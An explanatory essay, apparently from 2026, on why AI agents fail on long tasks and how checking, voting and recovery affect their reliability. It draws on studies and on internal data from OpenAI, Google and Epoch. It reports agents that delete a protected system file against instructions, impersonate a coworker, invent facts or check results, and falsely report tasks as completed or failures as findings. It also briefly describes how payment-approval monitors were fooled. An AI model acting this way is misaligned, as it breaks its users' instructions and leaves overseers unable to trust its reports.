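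*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that as tasks got longer, agents' success rates usually held steady or slipped a little at first, then dropped sharply. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and tested GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots in more than 3,100 runs. The drop came after very few added subtasks on websites and after more of them in operating systems and databases. Agents controlling simulated robots did much worse after almost any extension.

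Under the product rule, each added step of the same difficulty lowers the success rate by fewer percentage points than the one before, so the rule does not produce a plateau followed by a sharp drop. Errors may have become more likely as runs went on, or the added subtasks may have interfered with one another. An AI judge attributed 72.5% of the failures to problems during the run, such as bad plans, misread instructions and accumulated errors, and the other 27.5% to forgotten constraints, limited memory and false assumptions. In one example, an agent deleted a sensitive system file although the instruction not to modify such files was still in its context. An agent can thus get worse over a long run because it loses track of an instruction, even if it has made no earlier mistake.

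The best way to isolate the effect of a long run is to give an agent the same task early and late in the run. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, describes one such test. Web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks, but fewer than 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer history of interactions. Most of these failures happened because the agents lost track of the goal and repeated useless actions.

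### How errors enter a run and stay there

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. These early mistakes made the run fail, and the long wait was only their result.

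This pattern seems to be common. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated by hand 1,794 runs, with more than 63,000 steps in all, in which seven leading models worked on tasks by typing commands. The failures came mostly from mistaken beliefs about the task or the system. They typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

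In November 2026, Wang, Wen and colleagues examined how errors spread through 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. They had Anthropic's model Claude read each run in full and trace the failure to the earliest error that led to it. That error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of the runs, the error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it never carried out.

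The first error in a failed run can come early even if agents are no more error-prone at the start than later. If errors occur at a constant rate and a failed run contains three or four of them, the first will typically fall 16% to 21% of the way through. An agent that gets stuck also makes its run longer, so the first error falls earlier as a share of the whole run.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. One agent assigned to verify the work noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the result as verified. No response fully removed the original error. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the same problem returned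 in another form.

These figures cannot show how often agents recover, because the sample leaves out every run in which an agent repaired its mistakes and succeeded. Agents also repaired some mistakes in the failed runs. In 11 of those runs, Claude traced the failure to a later step than human annotators had. In most of these cases, the agent had already fixed the earlier error, and a different one caused the failure. No person checked Claude's annotations directly, but in 59% of the runs where the researchers could compare the two, Claude's choice of step was within one step of the human choice.

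### A model of error and recovery

Wang, Wen and colleagues use a simple model to show how much recovery matters. At any time, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. On each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*. A contaminated run recovers with probability *r*, fails with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated. If *C* and *X* are the chances that the run is clean or contaminated after *t* steps, then

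*C*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *q*) *C*(*t*) + *r* *X*(*t*)

*X*(*t* + 1) = *q* *C*(*t*) + (1 − *r* − *b*) *X*(*t*)

The run starts clean, so *C*(0) = 1 and *X*(0) = 0. The chance that it has not failed after *t* steps is *C*(*t*) + *X*(*t*). For illustration, the researchers set *q* to 3% and *b* to 5%, and compared an agent that never recovers with one that has a 25% chance of recovering on each contaminated step. The table adds three more recovery chances, some between 0% and 25% and some above 25%.

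| Chance of recovery per step (*r*) | Errors repaired before they cause failure | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| 10% | 67% | 44% | 36% |
| 25% | 83% | 64% | 58% |
| 50% | 91% | 77% | 73% |

Every error starts a race between recovery and failure. Failure wins with probability *b*/(*r* + *b*). When errors are rare compared with recoveries, the risk of failure per step in a long run is therefore about

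*q* × *b*/(*r* + *b*)

With no recovery, every error is eventually fatal, and the risk settles at 3% per step. With *r* at 25%, only one error in six is fatal, and the risk is about 0.5% per step. An agent with no recovery would need an error rate below 0.6%, instead of 3%, to survive 100 steps as often.

Recovery therefore matters most in long runs. Short runs often end before an error has had time to cause a failure, so the difference recovery makes is small at first and grows with every step. The error rate still matters, since halving *q* roughly halves the risk of failure whatever the value of *r*. But an agent that rarely notices its mistakes can become much more reliable by noticing more of them, even if it makes just as many. The gains shrink once recovery is common, as the last two rows of the table show.

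Recovery also seems to be partly a separate skill from accuracy. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) found that how often models recovered from errors was only partly correlated with the length of the task chains they could complete. GPT-5 did best on both, but some smaller models recovered well even though they completed chains of only moderate length. A company that picks an agent by its accuracy on short tasks could therefore overlook one that is better at long ones.

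The model's numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any agent. The model also assumes that recovery is as likely on the fiftieth contaminated step as on the first. Self-conditioning would make recovery harder as errors accumulate, as would any work the agent builds on a false belief. An outside check could make recovery more likely by catching errors the agent misses. The last column of the table matters more than the one before it to someone who wants to use the result, because a contaminated run can deliver a wrong answer without any visible failure.

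### Why the risk can seem both to fall and to rise

In this model, the hazard rises during a run even though *q*, *r* and *b* never change. A run that starts without errors cannot fail on its first step, but as it continues, it becomes more likely to contain an error that could make it fail. Without recovery, the hazard rises from zero towards 3% per step. Mittal's long chains and the sudden collapses on lengthened tasks also suggest a rising hazard.

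METR's results seem to conflict with the idea that agents become likelier to fail after their first mistakes. If they did, one might expect the hazard to be higher on long tasks, but the Weibull curves that fit the results have a hazard that falls with task length. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a LessWrong post that draws on its author's experience at METR, argues that this counts against simple versions of both the constant-risk account and self-conditioning.

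One possible explanation is that METR's curve mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a 10% chance of a fatal error on every step, and half are easy, with a 0.1% chance. On the first step, the average hazard is about 5%. After 20 steps, 12% of the runs on hard tasks are still going, compared with 98% of the runs on easy tasks. Nearly nine in ten surviving runs are now on easy tasks, so the average hazard on step 21 is 1.2%, even though the hazard for each task hasn't changed.

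The average hazard can fall even if the hazard rises on every task. Suppose the error rate rises steadily with each step and has doubled by step 21, to 20% on hard tasks and 0.2% on easy ones. Runs on hard tasks now fail even sooner, so fewer of them reach step 21, where the average hazard is 1.0%, lower than before. A falling average across tasks is therefore consistent with self-conditioning in every run.

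A similar mixture may explain a discrepancy in Mittal's paper. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step, which implies a 2% chance of completing eight steps under the product rule, but projects 42% success at eight steps and 24% at a hundred. These projections would make sense as averages over many combinations of model and task, if some combinations were almost perfectly reliable and others almost always failed.

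Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs on the same METR task usually all pass or all fail, which suggests that tasks differ greatly in how hard they are for a given agent. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, used tasks of one kind, and accuracy fell as runs went on. Both findings fit the mixture explanation, but neither proves it.

The hazard could also fall for other reasons. If longer tasks need fewer agent steps per minute of human work, as some of Khanal and colleagues' document tasks do, the risk per minute would fall even with a constant risk per step. Agents might also make most of their serious mistakes while working out what a task requires, and become safer once they understand it. The risk of a new error would then actually fall within a run, although damage from earlier errors could still surface later.

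To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to run an agent many times on the same task and record when each serious error occurred, whether the agent repaired it, and when the run failed. If a mixture of tasks is the whole explanation, the hazard on any single task should stay level or rise. Without such records, METR's curve can help a user decide how long a task to give an agent, but it can't show whether leaving the agent alone is safer in its fifth hour than in its first.

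## How checking, retrying and voting change the odds

Agents often overlook their own mistakes, but a check can catch them. A check is any test, by a program, another model or a person, that can reject an agent's work. If the agent then retries the rejected step, most errors may never reach the next step, and a long chain of steps can succeed even though single steps often fail.

### What a check is worth

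Suppose that an agent gets a step wrong with probability *ε*, and that a check catches a share *c* of the wrong results and makes the agent try again. The error rate that remains is roughly

*ε* × (1 − *c*)

The exact rate is slightly higher, because a retry can also go wrong and pass the check. The table applies the approximation to a task of 100 steps that must all succeed.

| Share of errors caught | 5% error rate per step | 1% error rate | 0.1% error rate |
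|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 50% | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 80% | 37% | 82% | 98% |
| 90% | 61% | 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

An agent that gets one step in 20 wrong, but has a check that catches 99% of its errors, completes the task more often than an unchecked agent that gets one step in 1,000 wrong.

Checks also reject good work. If a check wrongly rejects half of all correct results, the agent needs about two attempts per step. Errors also make up a larger share of accepted results, because fewer correct ones pass. For an agent with a 1% error rate and a check that catches 90% of errors, these wrong rejections double the error rate among accepted results, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The chance of success over 100 steps falls from 90% to 82%.

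Liu and colleagues show that if all attempts at a step are alike, allowing more retries makes an agent less likely to run out of attempts but does not make the accepted results more accurate. In their hypothetical example, a check rejects half of all attempts at each of 100 steps, and one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the whole task succeeds at least 95.6% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. Unlimited retries would raise the success rate only to 98%, because some errors would still pass the check.

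A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors together let through 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors. Two checkers are likely to miss the same errors when both are language models reading the same evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source of evidence that they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

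The share of errors caught also depends on how obvious the errors are. In another experiment that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, researchers made tools return faulty results, and agents flagged 91% of the explicit errors but only 59% of the wrong values that looked plausible. A check that does well on crashes and error messages may therefore do much worse on the mistakes that matter most in unsupervised use.

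### A million steps without an error

A system that uses voting asks a model the same question several times and compares the answers, so it needs no separate test of whether an answer is right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to complete a far longer chain of steps than any model could manage alone.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had found that leading models asked to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

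The researchers' system, MAKER, makes each move a separate task. In a fresh call, the model receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position. Because the model never sees the rest of the history, earlier mistakes cannot mislead it in the way Sinha and colleagues observed.

For every move, MAKER collects answers until one of them leads every other by *k* votes. Suppose that there are only two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, and that each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The right answer then wins with probability

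P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The formula holds because flipping every vote in a sequence that the right answer wins by a lead of *k* votes produces a sequence that the wrong answer wins by the same lead. The flipped sequence is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the original, because it contains *k* more wrong votes than right ones. At *p* = 0.99, a single vote has odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the right answer. A lead of three gives odds of 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1, and a lead of four gives about 96 million to 1.

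Over a million steps, a lead of three votes gives about a 36% chance that every step is correct. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99% and requires only about one more vote per step. Each vote added to the lead lets the system handle a task about 99 times as long at the same overall reliability, so the number of votes per step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

The method depends on small steps. If each call had to produce 500 moves, and each move were 99% reliable, all 500 would be right less than once in 150 attempts. The cost would be about 150 times as high as with single moves, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

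MAKER also discards suspect answers before they count as votes. In the experiment, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The reasoning in the long answers was often confused and circular. MAKER therefore discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Such answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

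The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, because they estimated that it would be the cheapest commercial model for the job. They calculated that requiring a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of success, and the system got all 1,048,575 moves right. Each move needed at least three answers, or more than three million in total, so using GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

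The votes were not fully independent. In a preliminary test, two runs over the same 10,000 steps shared no errors, which ruled out strong correlation across ordinary steps. But the full run contained a few unusually hard steps, including one that took 18 votes. In the sample answers for that step, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

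This success was possible because the researchers supplied the strategy in advance, each step was tiny and had one right answer, and wrong votes rarely coincided. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle, but their purpose was to test reliability over many steps. Most company work involves finding the steps as well as carrying them out, and two good answers may be worded differently, which makes votes hard to count. In a small follow-up, the system divided problems into parts by itself. It multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy.

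### When most votes are wrong

If a model is more likely to be wrong than right on some step, voting makes the outcome worse. With *p* = 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2%. One such step is enough to make a long chain fail, even if the model gets every other step right.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces must swap places along a line. The puzzle takes only a few hundred moves, and the researchers again supplied the strategy. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. The model usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly, for example by leaving one piece out of a long row of identical red ones.

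The remedy, also called LEAD, lets the model look ahead. The system first prompts the model for the next step several times and accepts the answer if all the responses match. If they differ, it prompts the model for the next eight steps, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made. Each remaining sequence counts as a vote on the disputed step, and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

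The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle. The voting column uses the same lead of three as MAKER.

| Moves required | One answer per step | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Looking ahead helps because a step that is hard from one starting point can be easy from another. On one puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

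The length of the puzzle mattered less than whether it contained a hard step. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of 224 moves, none of 255 moves and 96% of those with 288 moves. LEAD solved all the puzzles at all three lengths. A company that tested a voting system on tasks of one length could therefore misjudge how it would do on slightly different ones.

LEAD uses many tokens, and it can still accept a mistake if all the first votes agree on it. With o4-mini on the 195-move puzzle, it used about 7 million tokens per solution, nearly five times as many as voting. On a 323-move puzzle, GPT-5.2's first votes agreed on wrong answers so often that the researchers had to raise the number of first votes to 70. GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of the puzzles, using 43.5 million tokens each.

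Two remedies that Pushkin and Abbé did not test may be cheaper. They suggest numbering the pieces so that the model no longer has to copy long rows of identical symbols. They also found that different models struggle with largely different steps, so votes from several models might be more independent than repeated votes from one.

### Actions that an agent cannot safely repeat

Retrying and voting work only when a wrong attempt can be thrown away. This is true of a draft, a calculation or an edit to a file with a saved copy. A refund can offset a mistaken charge, but the customer was still charged, and nobody can reliably recall an email or restore deleted data that has no backup. Actions like these have to be checked before the agent takes them.

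Suppose an agent errs on 1% of the steps in a 100-step task. Checking and retrying corrects 90% of the errors on 95 of the steps, but the other five are irreversible and unchecked. The agent then completes the whole task 86% of the time, and those five steps cause about a third of the failures.

A retry can also create an error where there was none. If a payment service charges a customer but its confirmation gets lost, the agent receives only a timeout error. If it tries again, the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost confirmations with two small Llama models. The models completed 84% of tasks under normal conditions. When a confirmation went missing, they completed only 47% of the tasks they had completed without the fault. Repeating the request duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

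Better models avoid the simplest version of this mistake. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work. When a confirmation was lost after the action had taken effect, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because before retrying they usually checked whether the first attempt had worked.

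The same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs when the original request was delayed. They checked, found nothing and sent a second request, and then the first one arrived. Li proves that repeated checking cannot solve this problem unless the agent knows the longest possible delay, because a delayed request looks the same as a failed one until it takes effect. Waiting helped, but when delays varied widely, waiting up to an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

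The most effective remedy was to have the services accept idempotency keys, which are labels that an agent attaches to its requests so that a service carries out requests with the same label only once. When Li let every service accept these keys, the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. When software attached the keys automatically, the agent did everything exactly once in 99% of runs. The keys don't prevent mistaken actions, so a payment to the wrong account would still go through once.

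Reliability therefore depends partly on systems the agent's user may not control. A company can add idempotency keys to its own services and keep backups of its files. An intruder in someone else's network has only the safeguards already there, and repeating an action may also attract attention.

### Long runs by teams of agents

Software projects suit checks and retries because a program can test the code and developers can restore an earlier version. In *Harness-of-Harness*, Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs one model in three roles. A planner chooses a small improvement, a developer writes the code and tests it along the way, and a separate tester examines the result. The tester's report goes back to the planner, and the cycle starts again.

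In the longest run, the system worked for several days and more than 70 cycles without human help, and produced a playable first-person shooter with a story, graphics and sound. On three software benchmarks, three cycles raised scores by an average of 52% relative to the same agents working alone. On one, FrontierSWE, the score of an agent using GPT-5.5 rose from 22% to 73% over ten cycles.

These results show that agents can keep improving a project over a long run, but not how much of the gain came from testing, because each cycle also gave the model a new plan and three more turns. The game is also an easy test of reliability, because a player can enjoy it despite having enough small errors to make a payroll system useless.

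A team with a tester can still approve bad work. In 44 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, an agent checked something and wrongly passed it, sometimes by accepting an invented fact or confirming a good answer to the wrong question. The researchers had Claude judge which kinds of check could have caught the original error. It concluded that automated tests could have caught the error in 21% of the runs, and that an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught it in 74%. These are estimates, since nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place. Most of the tasks were research questions, which are harder to test automatically than code.

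Claude judged that retrying from a saved point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the error was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would probably have repeated it.

Agents that write their own tests may also leave much of their code untested. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 sets of proposed code changes by five coding agents. It measured coverage, the share of the changed code that runs during testing. Compared with the projects' existing tests alone, the agents' tests raised coverage by an average of 15.6 percentage points for Java code and 9.6 points for Python code. Among changes that included new tests, only 36% in Java and 23% in Python increased coverage at all. Even with full coverage, the tests could still miss wrong results.

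## How reliable agents are on real work

Most tests of agents come with complete instructions and a program that can score the result. At work, people often give agents incomplete requests and may not know whether the agent succeeded until they try to use the result. Several AI companies and research groups now measure how often agents succeed under those conditions.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

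OpenAI's researchers hand much of their coding and experimental work to agents, and the company estimates how often the agents finish it alone. The latest estimates come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks that agents completed with no human intervention:

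| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks in the second row are about twice as long as those in the first. If the risk of failure per hour were constant, agents that finished 46% of the shorter tasks would have finished 21% of the longer ones, but they finished 35%. For March, the same calculation predicts 5%, and the agents finished 13%. Success fell more slowly with task length than the product rule predicts, as it does in METR's tests.

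The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Compounding errors may explain part of this difference. An agent that misses a problem at one check of a training run may notice it at the next, but one wrong line can stop serving code from working.

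According to OpenAI's earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the company judged success by having an AI agent classify the outcome of each task, and it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so these details may have changed.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can distort the success rate. Suppose 100 tasks end in 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 uncertain outcomes. The reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. It is probably below 50% if researchers tend to abandon a session without comment when the agent has failed.

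An AI judge can also approve work that later turns out to be wrong. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the next day the company revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it.

The rule about intervention, by contrast, makes agents look less useful than they are. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Some interventions must have rescued a run that was going wrong, but a researcher may also step in to add an idea or a detail missing from the original request. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks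 that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks because the intern works under human direction.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. They presumably don't delegate work they expect an agent to get wrong, so agents would probably do worse on a random sample of all the researchers' work. The tasks they delegate also change over time, so the success rate can rise with the same models as researchers learn what agents do well, or fall despite better models as they trust agents with harder work.

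The change in the mix of tasks can greatly affect the average success rate. An agent that succeeds on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks would average 41% if monitoring made up 30% of its work, and 63% if monitoring made up 70%. Monitoring was among the uses that grew most between January and August, measured by how much text the agents produced. OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level work, which would have lowered the average. The company cautioned that changes in what researchers assigned could account for some of the improvement. Stronger models probably explain part of a doubling within seven months, but it's impossible to tell from the data how large a part.

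Researchers use agents heavily despite success rates below one half. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They evidently find agents valuable even though agents this unreliable couldn't be used unsupervised for most purposes.

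### Horizons of hours or of minutes

Google has published similar data about its own staff's use of AI in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document on how the company built and tested the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the card as updated on 13 October 2026.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses both companies' data to argue against forecasts based on METR's time horizons. Naam compares agents' 80% horizons inside each company with the horizons estimated from benchmarks. Those estimates rest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number that forecasters convert into a METR-style horizon. Naam also compares the horizons inside each company with AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025.

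| Estimate of the 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From the ECI, for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| From the AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| From the ECI, for the frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. He thinks benchmarks mislead because their makers choose tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which are tidier than real work.

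OpenAI's two success rates for October allow a rough check of Naam's 12-minute figure. If tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours are typical of the two bands, METR's type of curve gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. A Weibull curve gives the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of 10 minutes. Naam's figure is therefore reasonable if success on short tasks follows the same kind of curve. The 50% horizon is more certain because the measured success rates are close to 50%.

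Naam addresses the objection that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to get a result from data that do not contain it. If 15% of all requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as flat as the one METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, that makes the 80% horizon ten times shorter. If more than 20% are impossible, even an agent that completes every other task has no 80% horizon.

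The October figures roughly limit how much this objection can explain. If 40% of requests were impossible, the figures would fit a constant risk of failure per hour, and the agents would have an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes on the remaining requests. That is nearly twelve times Naam's figure, but the ECI estimate for the same model is six to seven hours, so a threefold gap would remain.

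The assumption is also extreme. Applied to the March figures, the same calculation implies that 59% of requests were impossible. That share is unlikely to have fallen to 40% in seven months unless researchers became much better at choosing tasks. More likely, many of the failures were on tasks that a skilled person could have done. Settling this would require measuring how often people succeed on the same requests.

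Another objection is that the index's 26.7-hour figure is converted from other tests, and METR had warned in May that its own tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's direct estimate of the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 1 hour 10 minutes early in 2026. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached between four and five hours by September. That is far below 26.7 hours, but more than 20 times Naam's estimate for OpenAI.

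Anthropic might also be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case their internal data would be a poor guide to the frontier. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, The Rundown AI reports. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. Because the figure is a share of the company's work, nobody can convert it into a success rate or a horizon. A lead for Anthropic could help explain why the ratio for OpenAI rises from 33 to 133 when Naam switches to the frontier estimate, but it can't explain the ratio of 33, which compares estimates for the same model.

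Naam is therefore right that extrapolations from benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the tasks that agents can finish alone 80% of the time for people at these companies. They probably overstate it by a factor of at least three, and the factor could be thirty. The exact horizons of 9 and 12 minutes are much less certain, since a modest share of impossible requests would change them severalfold. The slow growth since June is even weaker evidence, because researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work.

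METR measures its time horizons on well-specified tasks. Its charts are accurate for those tasks, but it is a mistake to treat a horizon as the length of any job an agent can do.

### Work good enough to use

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, judges agents by whether it could use their work, without estimating how long the work would take a person. An early test of this kind, *How close is AI to taking my job*, counted a task as complete only if the researcher who set it, Anson Ho, would want to use the result. Agents failed all of his tasks. In one, ChatGPT Atlas had to move an article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's website. It moved part of the article to Substack but handled the footnotes badly.

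Epoch has since expanded this test into its Automation Reports, which cover five kinds of work that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded six leading models against the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

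The product rule helps explain how an agent can meet most requirements and still produce nothing acceptable. Suppose a piece of work has 20 requirements and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the rest. It will meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. To meet all of them nine times in ten, it would need a 99.5% chance on each. Real requirements are not independent, and some faults are easy for a person to fix. But the calculation shows why an agent's average score can rise for a long time while the share of its work that an employer can accept unchanged barely rises, and why that share may then rise quickly.

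The agents did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples as a guide, it crammed in too much information, whereas Epoch's designer drew a simple chart.

In another task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It limited how much text they could produce so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then wrongly reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although the missing answers could have alerted it to its mistake. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have had no reason to suspect that the output limit had caused the failures.

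Fable 5.1 did well enough on one task, making a basic chart, that Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates that step in its daily work. The model produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. That is well short of 99%, but a person can usually see at a glance that a simple chart is wrong and ask for another. Agents can apparently take over such a step at a lower success rate than they would need for the pilot experiment.

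In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two in the title, which had the highest ECI scores. This supports Naam's doubts about using the ECI to predict success at work.

Agents also have low success rates on other tests with demanding standards. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth $600 each on average. Human judges compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and count the project as a success if the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8% of projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance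 jobs* gives 16.1% for the same model, compared with 2.5% for the best agent eight months earlier.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on 50 professional tax assignments that together include 1,789 files. The agents have to look for issues the client may have overlooked, and they pass only if they score at least 95% on the grading rubric. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it gains if their models appear to need more training. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested agents on workflows across linked business systems, such as those for personnel and customer service. It graded the final contents of the databases, not the steps the agents took.

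| Test | What counts as success | Best model in the test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Work at least as good as a paid professional's | Claude Fable 5 | 16% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | At least 95% on the grading rubric | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.8% |
| Business workflows | Correct final state of the databases | Claude Fable 5 | 51% |

These rates depend heavily on which tasks are tested. Many of the freelance projects involve video, audio or three-dimensional design, so a low score on them is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a company's spreadsheets. Two of the three results also come from a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

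The tests could also be too easy in one respect. Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests and found their tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. Someone has already worked out what the client wants and gathered the files. An agent that did well on all the projects might still fail at a freelancer's job if it could not do those things itself.

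### Average success and consistency

A success rate averaged over many tasks leaves open whether an agent that has done a job once will do it again. In 2024, Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced a measure of this in *tau-bench*, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. They called it pass^k, the chance that *k* repeated attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent passes *c* of its *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

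C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The final score is the average over all tasks. For example, an agent that passes three attempts out of four has a pass^2 of 3/6, or 50%, on that task. Researchers often report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It rises with every extra attempt, while pass^k can only fall or stay level. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on fewer than half of the tau-bench tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

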